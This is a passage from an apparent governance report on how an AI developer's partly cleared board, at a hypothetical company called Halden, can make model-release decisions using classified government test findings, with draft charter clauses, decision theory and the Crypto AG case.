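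Uncleared directors have no good way to decide when to ignore the committee's advice. They may accept every recommendation out of habit, in which case the committee decides while nine people share the blame. Or they may release a model against advice whose reasons they could not hear, because they could see the dollar cost of a delay but not the danger. Advice is good enough for a security budget, where the board can correct a mistake next year, but it is risky for a release.

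A committee veto is safer because a wrong release can do more lasting harm than a wrong delay. If the committee wrongly delays a model for a month, the company loses a month's sales and perhaps some customers. But withdrawing a model that can break into well-protected systems will not undo attacks already made with it, and a model that the public has downloaded cannot be withdrawn at all. The uncleared directors also keep power over releases, since the full board must approve each one. They can refuse a release on public evidence even if the committee has no objection.

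But a delay can do more than financial harm. A model that finds security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, so defenders stay exposed while they wait for it. A committee that never has to explain itself may also start using its veto on matters that have little to do with the secret evidence. The California agreement puts no time limit on OpenAI's committee. That may be reasonable when a committee can give the other directors its reasons, but it would be harder to justify when secrecy prevents this.

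Boards should worry most that a committee veto may give the government an influence it lacks in law. Because the company doesn't need a licence, an agency that dislikes a release can only try to persuade the company to stop it. But if the agency gives three directors an alarming briefing that they aren't allowed to check with the company's best engineers, and those three can stop the release by themselves, the agency has nearly the same power as if it could refuse a licence. The agency may well be right about the danger, but the committee should still have to test what it hears, and its veto should expire unless the members renew it.

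If the committee decides, the people who have seen the evidence would make the choice and answer for it. Excluded directors would not have to vote on evidence they could not see, or face a lawsuit over a finding they could not read. This arrangement is attractive when the decision depends almost entirely on one classified test.

Most release decisions also depend on the company's own tests, the state of its safeguards, what competitors have released and what customers will do with the model. At Halden, the best judge of model behaviour is the Canadian computer scientist. If the cleared committee decided every release, she would have no vote on any of them, even though the classified evidence might matter to only a few. The committee could also approve a model that the other six directors would have refused. And an agency could in effect choose who decides by withdrawing one member's access.

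For most developers, a temporary veto is the best default power to give the committee. The committee should decide alone only where the classified evidence clearly outweighs everything else, and it only needs to advise on budgets, contracts and general policy.

### Draft clauses for Halden

Halden's general counsel could start from a draft like this:

1. *Members.* The board appoints at least three independent directors who hold clearances or have applied for them. At least one serves on the audit committee, and at least one can interpret a technical test of a model. Officers and employees may attend by invitation but have no vote.
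2. *Subject.* The committee oversees classified information that affects the release, safeguards, security or withdrawal of a Halden model. Whatever the full board may lawfully hear stays with the full board.
3. *Access.* When Halden submits a model for government testing, the general counsel asks the agency to give at least two members access to the results. The committee tells the board if the agency refuses or does not answer.
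4. *Statement before release.* Halden releases a model that it has submitted only after the committee tells the board either that it has reviewed the results or that it could not obtain them.
5. *Delays.* Any member with access to a classified finding may delay a release once, for up to ten days. A majority of the members with access may delay it for 30 days and may renew that delay once. Two-thirds of all the directors may end any delay early.
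6. *Reserved decisions.* If at least two members have access, and all who have it agree that a release decision depends mainly on classified evidence, the committee makes the decision. It first hears the other directors' views on the unclassified evidence. It may approve the release only if the model also meets Halden's published safety framework.
7. *Reports.* The committee reports every action at the next board meeting, or within two days if it has delayed a release. It leaves out only what the law forbids it to share, and it asks the agency for permission to share more.
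8. *Staff and advisers.* The committee may question cleared employees without their managers present. It may hire its own cleared lawyer and technical adviser at Halden's expense.
9. *Meetings.* The committee meets at least four times a year and before every release to which clause 4 applies.

Clause 1 leaves out the chief executive, although he is cleared. As the senior management official, he already has a duty to stay informed about classified operations, and he can explain the results to the committee. If he also had a vote, he would be judging a release he had recommended.

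Clause 4 prevents an agency from blocking a release by saying nothing. It also prevents the directors from taking the committee's silence as good news. If the committee has not seen the results, all nine directors know that before they vote.

The delays in clause 5 add up to 70 days at most. Ending one early takes the votes of six of the nine directors, so if all three committee members vote to keep it, the chief executive and the five excluded directors must all vote to end it. This high threshold protects the committee only while the delay lasts. Once it runs out, the board can approve the release by an ordinary majority. Only clause 6 lets the committee refuse a release permanently, and under that clause, if even one member with access disagrees, the decision goes back to the full board.

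The committee decides when clause 6 applies, so it could stretch the clause to cover more and more releases. Requiring the committee to be unanimous and to hear the other directors first helps reduce this risk. The excluded directors also have some influence over the result through the safety framework, which they helped approve. If the committee uses the clause for two releases in a row, the board should probably ask why.

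Without clause 8, the committee would depend on the people it supervises. At present, the only people who can explain the government's assessment are two researchers whose bosses want to release the model. Both contractors' charters provide money for advisers. An adviser on classified work also needs a clearance and a need to know, so Halden should find one well before H4 is ready.

These powers are of little use if the company cannot afford to use them. Sharma recommends that, before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills and broken promises to customers. At Halden, the model would cover the longest delay under clause 5. Sharma also wants companies to identify who made any override and to record the reasons before the release. Halden could add this requirement to clause 5.

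The board must also decide how hard the charter should be to change. Halden's board could adopt it by resolution, as Lockheed Martin's did, but a simple majority could then repeal clause 5 on the day the committee delays H4. Halden could instead put clauses 5 and 6 in its certificate of incorporation, which the directors cannot amend without a shareholder vote. OpenAI's committee is protected by its contract with the company and the duty to notify California. Publishing the charter, as Lockheed Martin must, costs nothing and makes it harder to repeal a clause quietly.

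Suppose the NSA's assessment arrives three weeks before H4's planned release. The retired general and the chair have access, but the software engineer's application is still pending. The general thinks H4 needs a stronger filter against requests to attack computer networks. The chair thinks the assessment only repeats what Halden's own tests found. They cannot form a majority, so the general uses his right to delay the release by ten days. In that time they question the two cleared researchers, who show the chair that one result goes well beyond Halden's tests. The two directors then vote for a 30-day delay, and Halden's engineers build the filter. If the chair had not been persuaded, the general's delay would have run out and the board would have voted. Seven directors would have known at most that the two who had read the assessment disagreed about it.

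## Turning a classified finding into something the whole board can use

At Halden AI, only two of the nine directors have read the NSA's assessment of H4. Halden has four lawful ways to better inform the other seven. It can ask the agency for a version that everyone may read, ask it to brief more directors, dispute the classification, or look for the same danger with its own tests. A board should normally try them in that order, although its testers can start on the first day because they don't need anyone's permission.

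There is little time for this, because the government's access to a covered model lasts at most 30 days. Executive Order 14409 sets no deadline for agencies to respond to developers, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out.

### Asking for an unclassified summary

The assessment may already contain unclassified paragraphs that the whole board can use. Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009), requires agencies to mark which portions of a classified document are classified and which are not. The facility security officer can ask the NSA whether Halden may copy the unclassified paragraphs for the other directors. Halden should ask before copying them, because paragraphs that are unclassified individually may be classified when combined.

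If those paragraphs contain too little, the cleared committee should ask for a summary. Intelligence agencies often write part of a secret report, called a tearline, so that they can release it more widely. *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (Intelligence Community Directive 209), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2012, sets the rules. A tearline gives the substance of a report without its sources, methods or operational details, and its facts and judgements must be consistent with the original. The agency may therefore leave things out, but it should not turn an alarming conclusion into a mild one.

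Agencies generally answer a routine request for a tearline within seven days. They answer an urgent one within 24 hours, but only an imminent threat to people or the country counts as urgent, so a planned product release would rarely qualify. The requester states who will read the tearline and why, and may propose wording for the agency to approve. An agency that refuses must give its reasons, and the requester can appeal to the agency's head.

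Halden cannot enforce any of this. The directive governs intelligence agencies, and the deadlines apply to requests they make to one another. A test of an American company's model may not count as an intelligence report. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists the directive but notes that the policies are under review. Halden should therefore also cite Executive Order 13526, which directs officials to write for the lowest possible classification level, or in unclassified form, "whenever practicable". The order's instruction covers all classified documents but, like the directive, gives a company no right to sue.

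The assessment arrived three weeks before H4's planned release, so Halden would have its answer with two weeks left if the NSA kept to seven days. An assessment that arrived in the last week of the 30-day window would leave no time. Asking for a summary when submitting the model is better, because the agency can then write the assessment and the summary together.

Agencies are probably most willing to write for uncleared readers when they need those readers to act. In early December 2026 the NSA publicly warned organisations to upgrade their encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traced the warning to private talks that began in the summer. According to the article's text, which interstice (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could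 help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work. The post also highlights a claim that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. It is not clear what the companies' directors knew. Classification rules would not normally have stopped a company from telling its whole board about its own research, but the board might have needed the agency's help to understand why the government objected to it.

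### One finding in three versions

Suppose the classified assessment of H4 runs to twelve pages. It covers the networks that the testers attacked, the tasks they set, H4's scores, the secret threshold, and what the agency knows about foreign groups that attack similar networks. The general and the chair propose wording for a summary, and the NSA approves this:

> In government tests, H4 broke into networks like those that water and power companies use. It needed no human help and succeeded more often than any model now on sale. Halden's current filter stopped few of the attempts. The testers have high confidence in this result. A filter that recognises long sequences of attack steps would probably reduce the risk considerably.

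All nine directors can use this. They can ask the engineers how long such a filter would take to build and whether it would block legitimate security work. The Canadian computer scientist can compare the result with Halden's own tests. A director who still wants to release H4 on time has to explain why the danger is acceptable.

The agency might instead have approved only this:

> The government has identified national security concerns about H4's advanced cyber capabilities and encourages Halden to consider appropriate measures before release.

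That sentence may be accurate, but it would apply equally to a model that needs a week's repair and one that Halden should never release. It could frighten the directors into a delay without helping them decide how long to wait or what the engineers should do meanwhile. If the agency will add only one more detail, the committee should probably ask which change to H4 would reduce the risk. The board can act on that answer, which may reveal little about the test.

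The two cleared directors' proposed wording, like any paraphrase of a secret document, is classified until the NSA approves it, so they cannot draft it on an ordinary laptop or email it to Halden's lawyers. They should compare the approved text with the original. If it is misleading, they can ask the agency to correct it, but they cannot tell their colleagues what it leaves out. Halden could ask the NSA in advance to let the committee tell the board whether it considers the summary fair.

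### Asking for temporary access

If the NSA refuses to write a summary, or writes one that is too vague, Halden can ask it to brief one or two more directors. Government agencies have given executives in other industries classified briefings. Reuters reported in May 2013 that the FBI had given temporary clearances to scores of bank executives to tell them about the attacks then disrupting their websites. The executives joined a classified video conference from more than 40 FBI field offices. NPR reported in 2012 on similar sessions for the heads of technology companies, including one in 2010 at which officials warned computer makers that an attacker could permanently disable their machines. The Code of Federal Regulations also recognises a programme for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, through which the Secretary of Homeland Security can share classified information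 with chosen people.

In the bank and technology cases, officials wanted executives to fix something. Directors about to vote on a release have a weaker claim to the information, because the agency must still find that they need it for a government purpose. Halden can argue that the government wants a better filter and that the directors have to approve the delay and the money for it.

The briefing may take an hour, but no rule sets a deadline for arranging it, so it could happen within days if the agency is keen, or not at all within the 30-day window. Halden should send the names when it submits the model. Its software engineer is the obvious choice, because he can interpret a technical test and has already applied for a clearance. If Halden wants to add one of the excluded directors, it should first ask whether the board must amend the exclusion resolution.

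Under *Subpart E—Safeguarding* in the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies can also show classified information to people who would not normally qualify, but only in an emergency that involves an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the homeland. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and each recipient signs a nondisclosure agreement. In principle, the recipients could include the Canadian computer scientist, who cannot get an ordinary temporary clearance. The exception might apply if H4 were already attacking hospitals, but hardly to a routine release.

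Temporary access doesn't help the directors who aren't briefed, and it puts the new recipient under the same duty of silence as the general and the chair. If the software engineer attends the briefing, Halden gets a better reading of the test, but the engineer can no longer speak freely about that part of H4 to the rest of the board. After a single briefing, he may also have no notes and no chance to ask questions that occur to him later.

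### Challenging the classification

Section 1.8 of Executive Order 13526 encourages anyone with authorised access to challenge a classification that they believe in good faith to be wrong. The general or the chair can therefore bring a challenge, but the excluded directors, who lack that access, cannot. The Code of Federal Regulations sets the deadlines in *Subpart B—Classification* and in the appeal panel's rules, *Appeals of agency decisions regarding classification challenges*.

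1. *Ask informally.* The rules encourage this but set no deadline for an answer.
2. *Write to the agency.* The letter need only ask why the information is classified, or why it is classified at that level. The agency has 60 days to answer or to give a date by which it will.
3. *Appeal.* The challenger can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel after a final refusal, after 120 days without a first answer, or after 90 days without an answer to an appeal inside the agency. The challenger then has 60 days to file.
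4. *Wait for the panel.* It can overturn the agency by a majority of the members present. The agency's head then has 60 days to ask the President to overrule the panel.

If the assessment reached Halden through a classified contract, the contractor rules also apply. The company first asks the customer agency for a remedy. If that fails, it sends a formal challenge that identifies the problem, gives reasons and recommends a correction. If it receives no written answer within 60 days, it asks the agency that supervises its clearance for help.

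A formal challenge can easily take more than half a year, and the information stays classified throughout, so only the informal question is likely to help within 30 days. If the agency never answers, the challenger waits 120 days before appealing. Under the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO)'s *Appeal Procedures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* (2026), the panel's staff then have 30 days to notify the agency, which has 60 days to send the papers, so the panel may not have a file to read for 210 days. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because agencies had missed their deadlines. Even Congress can wait for years. According to the Congressional Research Service, 28 pages of a 2002 report on the September 11 attacks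 were released, partly redacted, only after a review that ended in 2016.

An uncleared director can instead request a declassification review. Halden cannot request one from an intelligence agency because, under the order, only individuals can. The director might wait up to a year for a first decision before she could appeal to the panel. Her request could also interfere with the general's challenge, because the panel rejects appeals about information that has been through a declassification or Freedom of Information Act review in the past two years. The directors should agree on one approach before anyone files.

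A challenge concerns only whether the finding should be secret, not whether H4 is dangerous or whether the NSA was right to call it a covered model. It may still be worth bringing for later releases, because the panel's decisions set precedents and agencies must update their classification guides to match. Halden's best target is probably a narrow question, such as whether a company may tell its whole board that its model is covered. An agency has much stronger grounds for keeping the test tasks and the threshold secret.

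### Reproducing the finding

Halden may be able to discover the same weakness itself. A company's test can be open while a government test of the same model is secret, because the President's order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.13 Classification* adds that information a contractor originates outside a classified contract can be classified only if it also incorporates classified information that the contractor has already seen. If Halden's uncleared engineers find by their own methods that H4 can break into a water company's network, that result normally meets neither condition.

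Rerunning existing tests may take a few days, but building new ones may take weeks, so Halden should build a broad set of tests before it submits a model. An excluded director can then see every result within the 30-day window, question the engineers who produced it and ask for another run. This gives her more power to check the evidence than any other method does.

The two cleared directors must be careful not to steer this work. If the general tells the engineers to try water companies, he has revealed part of the finding, and their results may become classified. He can instead ask the NSA to approve a hint, such as a recommendation to test attacks that last several hours. An agency may approve a hint even if it won't release the finding, much as the nuclear agency gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators without the secrets behind it.

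Reproduction fails when the government's test depends on something that Halden doesn't have. The NSA may know of unpublished software flaws, or how a foreign service would use the model. If H4 does badly at an attack in Halden's laboratory, it might still succeed with that knowledge, so a reassuring result does not disprove a classified warning. Reproduction can also fail for legal reasons. A test that Halden runs for the government may belong to the government, and nuclear weapons data may be classified from the moment it is created. If an engineer suspects that a result should be classified, the agency's 30 days to decide could use up the whole window.

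If the engineers find the weakness, the general and the chair can't confirm that it matches the assessment. The board doesn't need that confirmation to delay H4, because it can act on Halden's own evidence.

### What a cleared director may say

Before leaving a briefing, a director should ask the briefer whether she may mention that it took place, whether she may say that it affects a particular decision, and whether she may recommend an action because of it. She should get the answers in writing. The table gives examples, but an agency's instructions may change them.

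| What she might say to an uncleared director | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| "Our own tests show that the filter is weak, so I want a better one." | Normally, if she relies only on those tests and does not hint that the government agrees |
| "I went to a briefing on Tuesday." | Only if the briefing itself is not secret |
| "Please read the second sentence of the approved summary again." | Yes |
| "The summary leaves out the worst part." | No, unless the agency has approved that statement |
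| "That newspaper story is about right." | No. Leaked information stays classified, and she would be confirming it |
| "If you knew what I know, you would vote no." | No, unless the agency has approved saying that the evidence supports refusal |

A director who says "If you knew what I know" reveals that secret evidence exists and which way it points, which may itself be classified. Her colleagues can't test the claim, so she could win the argument even if the briefing was thin or she misunderstood it. She should argue from the open evidence and, if the agency allows, tell the board that she has asked for permission to say more. She should not invent a public reason to hide the secret one, since her colleagues would then be voting on a false account.

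A vote can also hint at classified information. If a director supports six releases in a row, attends an NSA briefing and then opposes the seventh, her colleagues can guess what she heard. It is unclear whether the secrecy rules would ever treat an honest vote as a disclosure. She should still vote as she thinks right, but she can lower the risk by giving unclassified reasons that she really holds.

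A director who usually answers a question can reveal classified information by declining to answer it. If the chair tells the board before every release that he knows of no classified concern, and then says nothing before the next one, the board can infer that he knows of one. The same happens if he denies each wrong guess and then refuses to comment on the right one. Government agencies avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny that certain records exist. A cleared director can likewise give one fixed answer to every such question, whether or not there is anything to hide.

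Under clause 5 of Halden's draft charter, only a member with access to a classified finding can delay a release on their own, so when the general uses that power, he reveals to the whole board that a finding exists and that it worries him. Halden could ask the NSA to approve the notice of delay in advance. It could also let any committee member use the ten-day delay for any safety reason, without saying whether the reason is classified. That would make the power easier to misuse, but a delay would no longer prove that the general had read something alarming.

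## Deliberating and voting when some directors know more

Even with a good unclassified summary, the cleared directors will usually know something about a model that the others do not, and the board still has to vote. Psychologists have tested how groups decide when their members hold different facts, and economists have worked out how much to believe someone whose evidence nobody else can see. A board can use their results to design its meetings, although neither group was writing about classified information.

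### Experiments on groups with divided facts

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. There were 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good, four bad and four neutral facts, while the other two each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

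In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read only ten facts about each candidate, which the researchers had chosen to make candidate A look worse. Each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and each good point went to only one member. Together, the four members still had enough information to see that A was the best candidate.

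Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose candidate A. Of the 38 groups with divided facts, only 18% did, although the researchers had warned everyone that their colleagues might know things they did not. Discussion tended to strengthen the mistake. In one version of the experiment, 61% of members preferred candidate B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards. All seven groups that chose A despite the divided facts started with at least two members who preferred A.

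Part of the explanation is that a fact everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he knows, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. Stasser and Titus also argued that people mostly mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

Later experiments have mostly had similar results. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups were about eight times less likely to find the best option when the facts were divided among members than when every member had all of them. Groups decided better when they brought up more of the facts that only one member knew. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching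 award. The groups spent more time on the facts everyone shared, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

### When the law forbids sharing

The students could have solved their problem by sharing what they knew, and a better chair or a longer discussion might have helped them do so. A board on which only some directors hold clearances lacks this remedy, because the law bars those directors from sharing classified information with the rest.

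The directors are better placed than the students in two respects. First, they usually know that a fact is missing and who has it, whereas a student could only guess. Second, three of the nine directors have all the information, because they are cleared to read the classified assessment and can also read everything the others can. Each student had only part of the information. The board therefore mainly needs a way to decide how far to trust those three directors.

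The board can also fail because directors don't share information they could safely discuss. At Halden AI, the Canadian computer scientist may notice an odd result in the company's own tests and not mention it because nobody asks. A cleared director may keep quiet about harmless facts because she no longer remembers whether she learned them in the briefing. The chair can reduce the first problem by asking each director in turn what she knows that is not in the board papers. The facility security officer can reduce the second by giving cleared directors a list of what they may discuss.

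*Uncovering hidden profiles* tested another remedy, devil's advocacy, in which someone has to argue against the favoured option. Groups that used it made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but they also had more personal conflict, and the benefit may shrink when the facts are divided more misleadingly. On a partly cleared board, an uncleared director is the safer choice for the role, because no one will take her objections to a release plan, however strong, as hints of classified information.

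### What an unverifiable warning is worth

When a cleared director says that a release worries her, her colleagues learn more if she wants what they want. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a simple version of this problem. A sender knows a fact and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender can say anything and faces no penalty for lying. The paper shows that when the two want different things, the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects parts of the proof but confirms the theorem.

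Suppose a model's danger can be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The uncleared directors want safeguards that match the danger, so a danger of 40 calls for safeguards of 40. The cleared director knows the true figure, but she is more cautious and wants safeguards 10 points stronger. Every director wants the safeguards to be as close as possible to their own ideal. If her colleagues believed every number she gave, she would report 50 for a danger of 40. They would learn to subtract 10, she would add more, and soon they could no longer infer the danger from her exact numbers.

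She can still send one of two vaguer messages, "low" or "high", and be believed. Her colleagues take "low" to mean a danger between 0 and 30 and set the safeguards at the midpoint, 15. They take "high" to mean 30 to 100 and set them at 65. If the danger is exactly 30, she wants safeguards of 40, which is 25 points from either setting, so she doesn't mind which word she uses. Below 30 she does better by saying "low", and above 30 by saying "high", so she has no reason to lie.

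If she wanted safeguards only 5 points stronger than her colleagues, she could credibly use three messages, with divisions at about 13 and 47. If she wanted them 25 points stronger or more, no message would be credible, because she would be tempted to say "high" too often for it to be informative. This matches Sobel and Crawford's general finding that messages can carry more information when the two people's preferences are more alike.

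Directors owe their duties to the same company, but their interests can still differ. A cleared director may be personally liable if she ignores a warning and the model then does harm, whereas shareholders seldom sue over a month's delay. She therefore has a reason to object too often. A former official may be inclined to trust his old agency. The chief executive may favor the release because he recommended it.

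*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of model with one in which people can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. When evidence can be checked, a director with a reassuring document would usually show it, so her colleagues can suspect the worst if she shows nothing. They cannot draw this inference when the document is classified, because the law keeps her silent whether it is reassuring or alarming. A summary approved by the agency partly makes up for this, since her colleagues can read the words themselves and know that she did not choose them alone.

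Real directors also meet many times, and one who exaggerates to win a vote this year may find that nobody believes her next year. Her warnings should therefore carry more information than a model of a single vote predicts.

### A vote that goes wrong without anyone making a mistake

The same problem appears when the board counts votes. Take a board of nine, three of whom have seen a classified test result, and suppose that all nine accept these figures:

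- Ten per cent of models at this stage are unsafe.
- The classified test flags 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones.
- Releasing an unsafe model does four times as much harm as holding back a safe one.

If releasing a dangerous model would do four times as much harm as holding back a safe one, a director should vote to hold the model when she puts the risk that it is dangerous above 20%. At 20%, the expected harm of releasing it (0.2 × 4) equals the expected harm of holding it (0.8 × 1).

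Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are unsafe and 900 are safe. The test flags 80 of the unsafe ones and 90 of the safe ones, which makes 170 flags in all. A flagged model therefore has an 80 in 170 chance of being unsafe, or about 47%.

Suppose the test flags the model now before the board. The three cleared directors put the risk at 47% and vote to hold the model. The other six know only the general figure of 10%, which is below the threshold, so they vote to release it, and the release passes six to three. All nine would have voted to hold the model if they had known about the flag.

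Every director in this example is careful and honest, but the board reaches the wrong decision because it counts the votes equally and two-thirds of them rest on less information. Out of 1,000 models, this board would release all 100 unsafe ones, while a fully informed board would release only the 20 that the test missed.

### Learning from an objection

The six uncleared directors can make a better decision if they hear the three cleared directors' position before they vote and treat it as evidence. To weigh that evidence, they need to know how often the cleared directors object when the test has flagged a model and how often they object when it hasn't.

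Suppose the three, acting together, object to 95% of flagged models and 10% of unflagged ones. Of the 100 unsafe models, they object to 76 of the 80 that the test flags and 2 of the 20 that it misses, or 78 in all. Of the 900 safe models, they object to about 86 of the 90 flagged ones and 81 of the 810 unflagged ones, or about 167. After an objection, the six should put the risk at 78 in 245, or about 32%, which is above 20%, so they should vote to hold as well.

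If *q* is the share of unflagged models to which the three object, the risk after an objection is (76 + 20*q*) / (161.5 + 830*q*). The table shows this risk for three values of *q*. Its last two columns show what would happen if the six always followed an objection.

| Share of unflagged models that draw an objection | Risk after an objection | What the six should do | Unsafe models held, out of 100 | Safe models held, out of 900 |
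|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | Vote to hold | 78 | 167 |
| 30% | 20% | Almost exactly undecided | 82 | 329 |
| 50% | 15% | Vote to release | 86 | 491 |

If the three directors with classified information object to half of all unflagged models, the six directors without it are right to outvote them, even though the three have seen a real warning this time.

The calculation assumes that the three directors' vote depends only on the flag, so once the six know whether the test flagged a model, an objection gives them no further evidence that it is unsafe. But one of the three may be a good engineer who objects to an unflagged model because she has found a real weakness, in which case her objection is stronger evidence than the table shows. If the weakness is already in the board papers, though, the six may count it twice. They should also not treat three objections as three separate warnings,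 since all three directors saw the same test.

The absence of an objection is also useful, because it lowers the risk to about 3% in all three cases in the table. This works only if the cleared directors have read the result, so Halden's rule that the committee must tell the board whether it has seen the assessment matters here too.

Better open evidence makes the six less dependent on their colleagues. If the company's tests had suggested a 15% risk instead of 10%, an objection would raise it to about 22%, enough to hold the model, even if it came from directors who object to half of all unflagged models. This assumes that errors in the company's tests and the government's test are independent.

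The six may have to guess how accurate the classified test is, because that may also be secret. The more they can learn about the model from an objection, the more they can also infer about the test result. Before hearing from the three, they would put the chance that the test flagged the model at 17%. After an objection, they should put it at 66% if the three seldom object to unflagged models, but only at 28% if the three object to half of them. A committee that objects only for good reasons is therefore more useful to the board, but also closer to disclosing the result. The committee should explain to the agency beforehand how the board will use its objections and ask for written approval.

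### Procedures for the meeting

The board can make objections more informative by agreeing on a risk threshold before anyone reads the assessment. A director who would hold back a model at a risk of 2% would object to every model in the example, because even an unflagged one carries a risk of 2.4%, so the others would learn nothing from her objection. If the board has agreed on 20%, an objection means that a cleared director puts the risk at 20% or more, whatever her own tolerance for risk.

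The board also has to define "unsafe" in unclassified terms, for instance as able to let an untrained person break into a hospital's network. It should not change the threshold after the briefing without a public reason, since the change could reveal what the committee heard. Few directors can reliably tell a 15% risk from a 25% risk, but even a rough figure will expose a disagreement about caution that they could otherwise mistake for one about the evidence.

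The six will not learn which models the test flagged, but they can use a record of past objections to estimate how readily the cleared directors object. With the figures in the example, the three would object to about 24% of all models if they objected to 10% of the unflagged ones, 41% if they objected to 30%, and 58% if they objected to half. At five models a year, the board would expect two or three objections over two years in the first case and about six in the last. From two years of objections, the six could probably identify a committee that objects to nearly everything, but probably could not make finer distinctions. A run of objections might also mean that the company has built several dangerous models.

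Directors may object less if they know that colleagues are keeping such a record. If the three objected to only 60% of flagged models, and still to 10% of unflagged ones, the six should still follow them, but the board would hold 50 of the 100 unsafe models instead of 78. The chair should make clear that nobody will blame a director for an occasional false alarm.

The uncleared directors should speak first. If Halden's retired general opens the meeting by objecting to H4, the others may stop examining the open evidence, and nobody will know what they would have concluded from it. They also need to make a starting estimate of the risk before hearing from him, or they will count his warning twice. Each uncleared director can report what she knows about the model and then give the board's secretary a private estimate of the risk. The committee then states its position, everyone may revise their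 estimate, and the board votes.

The estimates should stay private because early preferences are hard to shift. Stasser and Titus had 25 groups in which three members agreed at the start and one dissented, and the majority's candidate won in 24 of them. They did not test speaking order, so the argument for this rule is based on reasoning rather than an experiment.

The committee can impose a temporary hold without the other directors' agreement. In the worked example, a hold by the three cleared directors stops the flagged model at once, as a fully informed board would have done. But Halden's draft charter lets six of the nine directors end a delay early, and all six uncleared directors in the example want to release the model. Unless an objection changes at least one of their minds, they can cancel the hold on the day it begins. Halden could require seven votes instead, but three directors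 could then delay any model for 70 days, with or without a good reason.

If the engineers fix or reproduce the weakness during the hold, all nine directors can use that evidence in the second vote. If the engineers do neither, the six will have to make the same calculation again when the hold ends.

Uncleared directors who abstain can block a motion rather than leave the decision to those who know more. Under Delaware's default rule, a board acts by a majority of the directors present, so if all nine attend, a motion to release needs five votes. If the six uncleared directors abstain, the motion fails even if all three cleared directors support it. If the six stay away, the meeting normally lacks a quorum.

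Abstention makes more sense for a few directors who take an objection seriously but are not convinced by it. In the example, if two of the six abstained, there would be four votes for release, one too few. This works only if the board must approve a release. If management can release a model unless the board stops it, the motion is to delay, and the same two abstentions would leave that motion with only the three votes it already had. Halden's rules should therefore require the board to approve each release of a model that the company has submitted for government testing.

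### Crypto AG, where most directors did not know there was a secret

These procedures all assume that the uncleared directors know a secret exists and who has it. Most directors of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, apparently did not. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company from its founder, Boris Hagelin. Crypto AG sold secure machines to some friendly governments and weakened ones to many others, whose messages the agencies could then read.

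When Crypto AG's new owners set up a new board, only one member knew that the CIA was involved, according to the Washington Post's *How the CIA used Crypto AG encryption devices to spy on countries* (2020), reprinted in the Daily Herald. That member, Sture Nyberg, ran the company day to day. His successor as chief executive, Heinz Wagner, also knew.

Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* explains how the agencies that owned Crypto AG kept control without telling the rest of the board. Board members of a German trust company voted most of the shares for the agencies, which met regularly to set Crypto AG's policy in what the museum calls "covert board meetings". The official directors had equal votes, but the most important decision, which customers would get weakened machines, was never put to them.

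It is less certain who knew later. Georg Stucky, a member of the Swiss parliament, had been a director of Crypto AG since 1992. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, cites a CIA internal history and other files. According to those files, the company's executives told Stucky in spring 1994 who really owned it. In May 2020 he told the delegation that he had not known he was working for a company owned by American intelligence.

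The delegation thought the files' version probably came from executives who knew which directors they had told. But the history is not fully reliable. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English account of the findings, notes that the delegation accepted the history as authentic but found small mistakes about Switzerland. According to the history, Stucky shared the secret with the defence minister, Kaspar Villiger, but Swissinfo's *Former Swiss defence minister denies knowledge of Crypto-CIA links* reports that Villiger vehemently denies having known.

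In 1994 the Swiss federal police questioned Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran had jailed for nine months, and 20 other people, including directors, advisers and employees. Only two described any tampering with the machines, and the police ended their inquiry in 1995 without finding out who owned the company. GPDel reports that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 but told the police it had no sign that foreign agencies were behind the firm.

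Some of the engineers came closer to the truth than most of the directors. In 1979 Jürg Spörndli found that he could in theory break the company's main range of machines by comparing 100 characters of coded text with the original. Mengia Caflisch designed a machine so secure that the company sold the first 50 to banks and weakened the rest. "Not all questions appeared to be welcome," she told the Washington Post. The uncleared directors could have learned a lot by talking to these two. Halden's draft charter already lets the cleared committee question staff without their managers present, and the whole board should have the same right.

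The comparison is imperfect because Crypto AG's secret owners wanted its customers to have a flawed product, whereas an agency that briefs an AI developer's directors will often want the flaw fixed. An AI company's uncleared directors also know who is cleared, because the board passed the resolutions that excluded them. But Crypto AG's executives apparently chose which directors to tell, and executives at any company could do the same. A board can guard against this by asking agencies to brief at least one independent director whenever they brief the chief executive on a matter the board will decide.

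### How the vote affects each kind of equality

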